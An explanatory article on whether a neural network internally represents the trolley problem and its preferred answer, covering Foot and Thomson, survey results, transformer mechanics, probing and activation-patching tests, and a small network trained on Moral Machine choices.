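# Finding a trolley problem and its preferred answer inside a neural network

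## The trolley problem and how a neural network holds information

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can save them only by an act that kills one other person. In the lever case, the bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track where one person stands. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track and can save the five only by pushing a large person off it into the trolley's path. Both acts save five people and kill one, yet many people who would pull the lever would not push the person.

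Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recount all this and give an answer. A question for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is whether the dilemma and the answer also exist as something definite among the numbers inside such a model. Answering it requires some background on what counts as the answer to a trolley case and how a network holds information.

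### Foot's tram and Thomson's lever

The trolley problem began as a side example in an essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which compares two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one man. In the second, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. Foot thought most of us would tell the driver to steer towards the one man but would be appalled at the judge, and asked why, since in both cases one person dies to save five.

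One reply is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists use. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect, even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or as a means. The tram driver does not need the man to die, so if the man found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would have no reason to kill him. The judge does need his victim to die, so if the hanging failed, he would have to find another way to kill him.

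Foot had once found this convincing, but by 1967 she preferred a different account, in which people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one man to help others, which would violate the stricter duty.

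The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in a 1976 paper, which, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020), also introduced the footbridge case. Her later essay *The Trolley Problem* (1985) develops the bystander case, in which the driver faints and a passer-by is next to the switch. This change creates a problem for Foot's solution. A driver who does nothing kills the five people he drives into, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets them die. The bystander therefore chooses between killing one and letting five die, as does a surgeon who could cut up one healthy patient to supply organs to five dying ones. If killing one is worse than letting five die, neither of them may act. Thomson thought it clear that the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

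Thomson then considered a test for whether an agent uses the victim, which asks if the agent could still save the five had the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The bystander could, but the surgeon could not. She found even this test too simple because of a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one person on it stops the trolley. The bystander now needs the victim, yet Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

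Philosophers still disagree about the solution. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a later journal article on her work, Thomson decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's account. By her own 1985 reasoning, Foot's account would mean that the bystander may not pull the lever, though most people say the bystander may.

### What people answer

Psychologists have tried to find out which difference between the cases affects people's judgments. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point to two differences. The death is a side effect in the lever case but the means of saving the five in the footbridge case, and only the footbridge case requires personal force, the bystander's own effort against the victim's body. They collected 70,000 people's answers to the lever, loop and footbridge cases on a public website. Averaged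 over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the lever case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the order was the same in every country.

In the loop case the death is useful but nobody touches the victim, so these figures roughly separate the effect of using a death as a means from the effect of physical force. Support drops nine points when the death becomes a means, and another 21 when the bystander also has to push. The separation is only rough because many people find it hard to decide whether the bystander in the loop case intends the death or only foresees it. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested personal force more directly in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, with 27,502 participants in 45 countries who rated how acceptable the sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9. On the trolley dilemmas, force lowered the rating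 by between 0.59 and 1.10 points, depending on the cultural region. Their exclusion rules removed 81% of the sample, most often because participants already knew such dilemmas, but the effect remained when everyone was included.

The order of the cases is stable, but the approval rates are much less so, especially for the footbridge. In *Many Labs 2*, a large project to repeat well-known psychology experiments, Klein and colleagues (2018) found that 71% of 6,842 participants thought it permissible to divert the train and only 17% thought it permissible to push. (In their version, the person who diverts the train is on board, not beside a lever.) In *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, a study of Venezuelan students with 88 in each group, 84.1% would pull the lever and 18.2% would push. Awad and colleagues' figure for pushing was 51%, three times the share in Klein and colleagues' study, even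 though they asked what the man *should* do, a stricter standard than what he *may* do. The difference more likely reflects who answered. Their participants were volunteers on a viral website, and of those who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men and 75% were under 32. The lever case has outliers too, such as *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, in which only 50.7% of 1,135 respondents called the sacrifice right in the impersonal trolley scenario.

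Professional philosophers lean the same way as the general public, but more of them abstain. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In the lever case, 63.4% favored switching and 13.3% favored not switching (PhilPapers, *Trolley problem*). In the footbridge case, 22.0% favored pushing and 56.0% favored not pushing (PhilPapers, *Footbridge*). The rest were undecided, found the question unclear, thought there was no fact of the matter or gave some other reply.

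### Three meanings of "preferred answer"

Anyone looking for the "preferred answer" inside a network has to say whose preference they mean. It may be the conventional answer, the one most people give, which is to divert the trolley in the lever case but not to push in the footbridge case. However, the survey by Awad and colleagues shows that in some populations, at best a weak majority opposes pushing.

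The preferred answer may also be the one an ethical theory implies. A utilitarian judgment counts an act as right when it produces the most well-being overall, which in these cases means saving the most lives. A deontological judgment depends on the nature of the act itself and on people's rights and duties. Or the preferred answer may be a particular model's verdict, meaning the answer it is most likely to output. This need not match the public's answer or any theory's.

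The philosophers' replies show how far the first two meanings come apart. One set of counts, for 1,401 respondents, appears in the PhilPapers results for both questions, and it almost certainly crosses the one with the other:

| Lever case | Footbridge case | Philosophers | What the pair fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert | Do not push | 690 | The conventional answer |
| Divert | Push | 370 | Simple utilitarianism |
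| Do not divert | Do not push | 334 | A flat rule against killing |
| Do not divert | Push | 7 | None of these |

The conventional pair of answers fits neither simple utilitarianism nor a flat ban on killing. Producing it takes something like the doctrine of double effect, or a plain aversion to pushing people. We learn very little when a model outputs "divert" in the lever case, because utilitarians and ordinary respondents agree there and differ only in the footbridge case. Even there, a utilitarian answer need not come from utilitarian reasoning. Bago and colleagues call a response utilitarian when it is consistent with utilitarianism, but they warn that people may give it for quite other reasons, and the same caution applies to a network.

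### From a trolley sentence to a verdict

Suppose the prompt is: "A trolley will kill five people unless you pull the lever, which sends it down a track where it will kill one. Should you pull the lever? Answer yes or no." Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that predicts what comes next in a text like this.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own list of numbers, which the model learned in training. A medium-sized model might use 4,096 numbers per token. At this point the list for "lever" is the same whether the text is about a trolley or a coffee machine. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds its output to the numbers. A token's hidden state is its list after a given layer.

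A layer has two parts. The attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a query vector *q*ᵢ from the hidden state, and for each token *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key vector *k*ⱼ and a value vector *v*ⱼ. The weight on token *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens up to *i*. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the hidden state at *i*. At the word "it" in "sends it down a track", some head might put most of its weight on "trolley", so that the hidden state for "it" comes to include information about trolleys.

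An attention head draws only on the current token and earlier ones, so the hidden state for "trolley", the second word of the prompt, cannot contain anything about the lever. If a lever prompt and a footbridge prompt open with the same sentence, their hidden states are identical up to the first word that differs. Only later tokens can hold information about the whole dilemma. The last token of the prompt is the natural place to look for a verdict because the model computes its answer directly from that token's hidden state.

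The other part of the layer, the feed-forward block, works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and passes it through a function that keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to roughly zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the product to the hidden state.

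After the last layer the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with an output vector for that token, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "yes" scores 2 points more than "no", it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. With no other token in the running, that makes 88% against 12%. The verdict is "yes", though a program that draws its tokens at random from these probabilities will still print "no" about one time in eight. (Many recent models first write out a stretch of reasoning. Each token of it joins the prompt, and the verdict depends on that text as well.)

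The gap between the two scores is also the dot product of the final hidden state and the difference between the output vectors for "yes" and "no". Every transformer therefore has a yes-versus-no direction at its end. This direction applies to "Is Paris in France?" as well as to trolley problems, so finding it does not by itself identify anything moral.

What the probabilities mean depends on how the developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Given a trolley question, it may answer or continue with more variants of the dilemma, as a philosophy handout would. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train a base model further on requests paired with good replies, and usually on judgments of which of two replies is better. This training changes the network's weights and hidden states, and possibly its verdict. A high probability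 of "yes" in a base model reflects what tends to follow such a question in writing. In an instruction-tuned model, it also reflects what the developers rewarded, which can include declining to take sides. A result about one kind of model may well not hold for the other.

### Concepts as directions

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. This space is called the latent space, and it contains every possible hidden state. Distances and angles work there as they do on paper.

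Much interpretability research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in latent space. For a unit vector **v** in that direction and a hidden state **h**, the dot product **h**·**v** measures how much of the concept is present in **h**. The classic example comes from word vectors, an older and simpler technology, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen". If a network had a direction for "this death is a means", hidden states late in a footbridge prompt should lie further along it than those late in a lever prompt. Adding the direction to the lever prompt's hidden states should also change what the later layers compute.

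It is uncertain how much of a trolley case could fit this pattern. A direction suits something that comes in degrees, such as how violent an act is. A dilemma is more like a set of relations between choices and outcomes, in which some people die if the agent waits and another person dies if the agent acts. Representing it might take several directions together, or something other than directions. Networks also don't necessarily use the concepts people would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned a kind of modular addition, the arithmetic used on clock faces. The network used Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this only afterwards.

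According to Sharkey and colleagues, early interpretability researchers followed neuroscience in studying networks neuron by neuron, but found that single neurons respond to several kinds of input rather than to one concept each. This is called polysemanticity, and attention heads show it too. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network can use many more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions.

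A toy network with two neurons and three concepts shows how that can work. Trolleys are the direction (1, 0), chess is (−0.5, 0.87) and bread is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three point away from each other at equal angles. A text about trolleys alone gives the hidden state (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the trolley direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so if later neurons discard negative values, only the trolley value remains. The first neuron's value rises for trolleys and falls for both chess and bread, so someone who watched only that neuron could not name a concept it stands for.

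Real models have room for far more concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, so many more can fit with little overlap. That overlap causes interference when several concepts are active at once. In the toy network, a text about trolleys and chess gives (0.5, 0.87), and each concept measures at half strength. Most text uses only a few of a network's concepts at a time, which keeps the interference small. A trolley prompt may cause more, since it combines death, numbers, force, intention and railways in three or four sentences.

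## What would count as finding the dilemma and its answer

A network has so many overlapping directions that a search will nearly always find one that separates trolley prompts from other text. That direction may represent the dilemma, or it may represent railways, violent death or the style of philosophy exercises. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand what they are looking for and what evidence would show whether they have found it.

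### The dilemma, the verdict and the link between them

The search is for a representation of the dilemma, a representation of the verdict, and a causal link from the dilemma to the verdict.

A representation of the dilemma would be something in the hidden states that tracks whether the agent must either let several people die or cause the death of fewer. This is different from tracking whether a text is about trolleys. A tram timetable is about trolleys but poses no dilemma, and a decision about where to send floodwater can pose one.

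A representation of the verdict would track the answer the model is going to give. To train a probe for it, researchers need labeled examples, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such labels are hard to get for anything other than beliefs about the world. For a verdict, the label has to be the model's own answer, and sometimes it gives none. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) coded 31 replies to trolley prompts, and several contained no verdict because the model said only that the answer depends on one's values, so the labels need a third value besides yes and no. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites evidence that models form a decision internally before it appears in their text, so the tokens before any written reasoning are also worth searching.

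Yes-or-no questions make a model's verdict hard to isolate. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a single "yes" combines the verdict, the word "yes" and that option's position in the prompt. To separate them, Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, asking both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. Huang also printed the options in both orders and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "no" by 0.91 out of a possible 1. The word accounted for 0.70 and its position for 0.21. A direction that predicts such a model's answers might encode the word it is about to output rather than its verdict.

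A preference for doing nothing can also be mistaken for a moral judgment about the outcome. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote each scenario in two versions. In one version of a deer scenario, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if the agent says so, and in the other the friend will do it unless the agent steps in. A model that declines to act in both versions has chosen opposite outcomes for the deer, so it is favoring inaction. Across 218 scenarios selected to be hard, the share in which a model declined to act in both versions ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Randomly selected scenarios gave lower rates. In the usual lever case, doing nothing means that the five die, so a preference for inaction looks the same as a judgment against sacrificing the one. To separate them, researchers would need a version in which the trolley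 will take the side track and kill the one unless the agent sends it back towards the five.

A network may represent both the dilemma and the verdict without the first causing the second. It might detect a dilemma but produce "yes" only because "yes" often follows the words "pull the lever". To establish a causal link, researchers have to change the dilemma representation and see the verdict change to match.

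Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define what such a match involves. They begin with a simple causal model of the computation, such as a circuit that checks whether inputs 1 and 2 are equal, whether inputs 3 and 4 are equal, and whether those two results agree. A network implements the circuit if some translation τ from network states to circuit states satisfies

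τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i)),

where *L*ᵢ is the network under an intervention *i* and *H*_ω(i) is the circuit under the corresponding intervention. In other words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as making the equivalent change in the circuit. In their small example network, no single unit stands for "inputs 1 and 2 are equal". One unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and both set negative results to zero, so the inputs are equal exactly when both units are at zero. Someone can test this by copying the two units' values from a run with unequal inputs into a run with equal ones. The output should change just as it would if the circuit's first comparison had failed. This copying is activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention.

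For a trolley case, the circuit might compute the verdict from three variables: the number of people who die if the agent waits, the number who die if the agent acts, and the kind of act. The patch must change only the part of the network that supposedly holds one of these variables. Copying the whole hidden state of the last token after the last layer would always transfer the other prompt's answer, even if the dilemma had no effect on that answer.

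### Tests for a representation

A candidate representation should carry information about its target, be specific to that target, affect what the network does, and be capable of misrepresenting the target. Most of these criteria come from Harding (2023), who devised experimental tests in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* for three criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept: information, use and misrepresentation. She regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strict conditions. Her tests address specificity by requiring that other properties be left unchanged. Specificity is listed separately here because many other properties tend to occur alongside trolley problems.

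The test for information is a successful probe, meaning one that predicts the property accurately on prompts it was not trained on. The quantity of interest is the mutual information

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

which is how much the hidden state *h* reduces uncertainty about the property *Z*. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), the uncertainty that remains, so a low loss guarantees a minimum of information. If half the prompts are dilemmas, the uncertainty to begin with is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.8 bits.

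However, a probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by learning the words one by one. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

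Memorization is a greater danger with trolley prompts because there are few of them. A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers can fit any labeling of almost any set of 4,097 points, and a study may have only a few hundred prompts. For a suitable control task, researchers would give each scenario a random label, shared by all its paraphrases, then train a probe on some paraphrases and test it on others. If this control probe does well, it can recognize individual scenarios, and the researchers should test the real probe on scenarios absent from its training data.

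Low selectivity on a control task is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the probe itself accounts for all of its accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot help with a random task.

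High selectivity can also mislead. If every dilemma in the data mentions a trolley and no other prompt does, a probe that only detects the word "trolley" will be both accurate and selective. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong a claim for a trolley probe.

A different control, used in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), deals with this problem. The paper had to check that its probes were not just detecting a hidden state's position in the text. It shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The control probes could still use position, so any better performance by the real probes must come from something else. Researchers could likewise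 shuffle dilemma labels among prompts with the same vocabulary, but this only works if some of the trolley prompts contain no dilemma.

Information can also be present in a hidden state without affecting the output, which is why Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only for generating hypotheses. To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding removes that information, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In one of her examples, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring both to about 50%. If the model switches to 99% "was", the intervention has damaged something else. Similarly, removing the number of victims from a lever prompt should make the model less sure about pulling the lever but should not affect what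 it says about the trolley's color.

If removing a single direction leaves the verdict unchanged, the network may still use the information, because it may hold the same information along other directions. Harding therefore requires that every plausible probe recover less of the information after the intervention, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A changed output is not enough to confirm that the network uses the information either, since removing almost anything active can disturb a network. To account for this, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares each feature it removes with three matched control features. Even a clean intervention leaves some doubt about what a feature represents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that neither describing a feature nor intervening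 on it can determine this precisely.

A less obvious requirement is that a representation can be wrong. Suppose some component responds to the lever case and also to a story in which the five people on the track are already dead. It may represent dilemmas and be wrong about the second story, or it may represent trolley stories and be right about both. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests looking at the function a representation serves in the larger system. Harding's test does this by correcting the supposed error. In her invented example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the hidden state to indicate a noun should make the model accept the sentence.

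Such a test needs a standard for better and worse answers. The lever case has no standard that everyone accepts, but the story in which the five people are already dead has one, because pulling the lever there kills someone and saves nobody. If a model's answer is to pull the lever, and correcting the suspected dilemma representation changes that answer to "no", the component probably represented a dilemma and misrepresented this one.

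*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain why a system succeeds or fails. Errors would still be useful evidence here because they distinguish a dilemma detector from a trolley detector.

### Recall, computation or wording

A network could reach the conventional answer in at least three ways. On the recall hypothesis, it recognizes a famous puzzle and retrieves a stored answer. On the computation hypothesis, it works out an answer from who is harmed, how many and by what act, using mechanisms it also uses for other judgments. On the wording hypothesis, it has no stable representation of the dilemma, and the phrasing of the prompt determines its answer.

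Recall is plausible because models answer other puzzles from memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, without extended reasoning, on 30 well-known riddles and on altered versions with no trick in them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones, whereas people did better on the altered ones. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail on its altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that models also repeated old solutions when tested on 149 variants of 25 logic puzzles.

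Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, added a third version. They made famous puzzles trivially easy with small edits, then rewrote the easy versions in a new setting with the same logic. On 64 such puzzles, GPT-4o solved 58% of the originals, 33% of the easy versions and 52% of the rewritten easy versions. All nine models did better on the rewritten easy versions than on the easy versions that kept the familiar wording, so that wording caused some of the errors. The effect was small in the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 73%, 75% and 80%. Unlike the lever case, these puzzles have correct answers, but the same design could show whether a trolley verdict depends on familiar text.

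*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) gives a simple form of the computation hypothesis by assuming that a moral choice breaks down into who is affected, how many there are and which side they are on. Explaining the footbridge case also requires a factor for the kind of act. Models' answers mention such factors. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), for example, DeepSeek's answers justified pulling the lever by the number of lives saved and rejected pushing because direct killing is impermissible. But these reasons are standard in writing about the trolley problem, so a model could have stored them along with the answers.

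*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) offers a better test. One of its criteria is uniformity, meaning that a representation works the same way across different subjects. If a network computes its verdicts, a direction for "this death is a means" that researchers find on trolley prompts should also work on prompts about hospitals or wars, but there is no reason to expect this if the network only recalls them.

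The double refusals that Lee and colleagues counted and the models' bias toward the word "no" lend some support to the wording hypothesis. But Huang also found that when the models rated each course of action on numerical scales, their position on a dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms of the question, on an axis from −1 to 1. The models also stated their decisions in free text, which a separate model classified, and these decisions agreed closely with the ratings (the median correlation was 0.87). Wording alone therefore probably doesn't determine these models' decisions. However, Huang measured only outputs, which could be consistent either because the models recall an answer or because they compute one.

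The wording hypothesis would also be hard to establish by looking inside the network. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that any search assumes something about where a concept is and what shape it has. A search for one linear direction in one layer could fail because the network has no stable representation, or because the representation has a different form or is elsewhere.

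### Four prompts that separate the hypotheses

A few prompts can show how these hypotheses differ in practice. Each prompt below would end with "Should you do it?"

- **Lever:** A trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever, which sends it down a track where it will kill one.
- **Floodwater:** Floodwater will drown five people unless you open a gate, which sends it down a channel where it will drown one.
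- **Five already dead:** A trolley will run over five people who are already dead unless you pull a lever, which sends it down a track where it will kill one living person.
- **Footbridge:** A trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him.

Earlier papers have used similar variants. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) presents the trolley decision as an equivalent airplane crash, and *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) has a trolley heading away from the five people.

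Suppose the model answers "yes" to the lever prompt, and researchers have found a component that responds to that prompt and that they think is a dilemma detector. The table lists the detector's expected state on each prompt, followed by the verdict. It is an illustration, not a published experiment.

| Prompt | Recall | Computation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | On; yes | On; yes | Both change with the phrasing |
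| Floodwater | Off; no clear prediction | On; yes | Both change with the phrasing |
| Five already dead | On; yes | Off; no | Both change with the phrasing |
| Footbridge | On; no | On; no if the kind of act counts, yes if only numbers do | Both change with the phrasing |

A model could give the conventional answers to the two classic cases through either recall or computation, so those answers don't show which it used. The floodwater and dead-people prompts distinguish the two. They also test whether the detector responds to dilemmas or to trolleys, which a probe trained only on classic trolley cases and unrelated text could not reveal. A fifth prompt, with floodwater heading for five people who are already dead, would complete the design, because the trolley and floodwater vocabularies would then each appear with and without a dilemma.

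Real results would be messier than the table. A model might recognize the floodwater prompt as a trolley problem and retrieve the stored answer, which would look like computation. It might also have a stored answer to the dead-people prompt if that variant appeared often in its training data. A model can also use both recall and computation, computing an answer when the prompt resembles nothing familiar. New scenarios would help with these problems, as would many paraphrases of each prompt, with "yes" meaning "act" in half of them. The paraphrases would test the wording hypothesis directly, because it predicts about as much variation among versions of one prompt as between different prompts.

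The same prompts can be used to test whether the detector's activity affects the answer. Researchers could write the lever and dead-people prompts as a minimal pair, with "five people who are still alive" in the first and "five people who are already dead" in the second. They would then copy only the detector's activity from the dead-people prompt into the lever prompt. If the network computes its verdict from the dilemma, the answer should move from "yes" towards "no", while answers to neutral questions about the same story stay the same. If the detector only recognizes trolley stories, its activity is the same on both prompts, so the copy should change nothing. Copying from the floodwater prompt should have the opposite results. The answer should not change if the network computes it, but if the network recalls a stored "yes", the copy should remove the cue for that answer.

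If these predictions also held for scenarios that weren't used to find the detector, the evidence would reach the highest of the six levels of claim in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which requires an explanation to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. A successful probe alone supports only the lower-level claims that information is present in the hidden states and that a decoder can recover it.

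## A small network trained only on trolley-style choices

The simplest place to look for an answer to a trolley problem is a network that has never processed text. Such a network can't recall the problem from its training text, as a language model might, and its answer can't depend on the wording of a prompt. Mayank Goel, Aritra Das and Paras Chopra built one for *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*. It is a transformer with two layers and about 104,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained only on people's choices in trolley-style dilemmas.

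### The Moral Machine

The choices come from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car can stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 possible characters that include a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A visitor sees 13 dilemmas per session. One is entirely random, and each of the others focuses on species, age, gender, fitness, social status or the number of characters. The site also randomizes which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

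The visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters, for example, was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones. These visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. (Researchers have also put such scenarios to language models, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).)

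In some of the dilemmas, such as when five pedestrians are ahead of the car and one is in the other lane, swerving is much like pulling the lever. No dilemma resembles the footbridge case, because nobody pushes anyone and neither group's death is the means of saving the other. The website offered the lever, loop and footbridge cases in a separate mode, but Awad and colleagues excluded those answers from this analysis. A network trained on the main dataset can therefore learn, at most, the conventional answer to the lever case.

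### How a choice enters the network

The network receives labeled tokens instead of a description in words. Each side of the choice has 23 tokens, one for each type of character or circumstance, even when that type is absent. Twenty of the types are presumably characters. The other three seem to describe the situation. Goel and colleagues name two of them, the crossing signal and whether the car has to intervene, and the third is probably the dataset's marker for passengers.

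Each token starts as a vector of 64 numbers, made by joining three shorter vectors:

**e** = [**E**_type(*c*) ; **E**_number(*n*) ; **E**_side(*t*)].

The first 32 numbers encode the type *c*, the next 16 encode how many there are, and the last 16 encode the side, 0 or 1. The researchers chose this breakdown in advance, so the network did not learn it.

An extra summary token collects information from the other 46. Every token can use information from every other token, unlike in a chatbot's transformer. After two layers, a small final network converts the summary token's hidden state into a single score *f*, and the function σ(*f*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score into a probability of sparing side 1.

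*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) explains one real entry. A car is carrying a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. If it stays on course, it hits a barrier and all four die. If it swerves, it kills five pedestrians crossing legally: the same four characters and a male athlete. If the passengers are side 0 and the pedestrians are side 1, the two stroller tokens have the same first 48 numbers and differ only in the 16 that encode the side. The two male-athlete tokens also differ in their count, which is zero on side 0 and one on side 1.

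The network may give a different answer if the same groups swap sides. Goel and colleagues observed this asymmetry and corrected for it by running each choice in both orders and averaging:

*p*(spare *O*₁) = ½ [σ(*f*(*O*₀, *O*₁)) + (1 − σ(*f*(*O*₁, *O*₀)))].

In an example with invented scores, the pedestrians score 0.8 in the first order, which is a probability of 0.69. In the swapped order, the passengers are on side 1 and score −0.4, a probability of 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for the pedestrians. The pedestrians' average is about 0.64, so the prediction is to spare them. The visitor who faced this dilemma spared the four passengers, so the prediction would count as an error.

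The averaging takes place outside the network, so no single hidden state contains the final probability. A search inside the network can find only the answer from one of the two runs.

### Accuracy and the value of each character

Goel and colleagues used 5.4 million records from visitors who filled in the site's survey. For testing, they set aside 1.7 million scenarios that occurred only once, so that no test scenario appeared in training. The network correctly predicted 77.1% of the test choices. A larger version with three layers and four heads per layer reached only 77.5%.

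No model could get close to 100%, because people given the same dilemma often disagree. An earlier study suggests that 77% is near the limit. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, compared several models on 12.5 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their simpler models give each side a value

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where *u*ᵢ is the weight of character *i*, *l*ᵢ is 1 if that character is present and 0 if not, and *λ*ₘ is the weight of a principle that applies when *f*ₘ is 1. The side with the higher value is more likely to be spared.

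| Model in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All characters weigh the same | 57.1% |
| Each character has its own weight | 73.2% |
| Plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Plus the type of dilemma, such as old versus young | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The two studies used different subsets of the data, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But a weighted list of characters evidently predicts most of what is predictable. Interactions account for part of the rest. When the choice was between a pregnant woman crossing illegally and a cat crossing legally, 77.9% of visitors saved the woman. The model with the two penalties predicted 41.1%, while the neural network predicted 79.7%. Species seems to override the other considerations, though less so when all the humans are criminals. A follow-up paper, *Scaling up Psychology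 via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), confirmed with new experiments that people dehumanize criminals in such choices.

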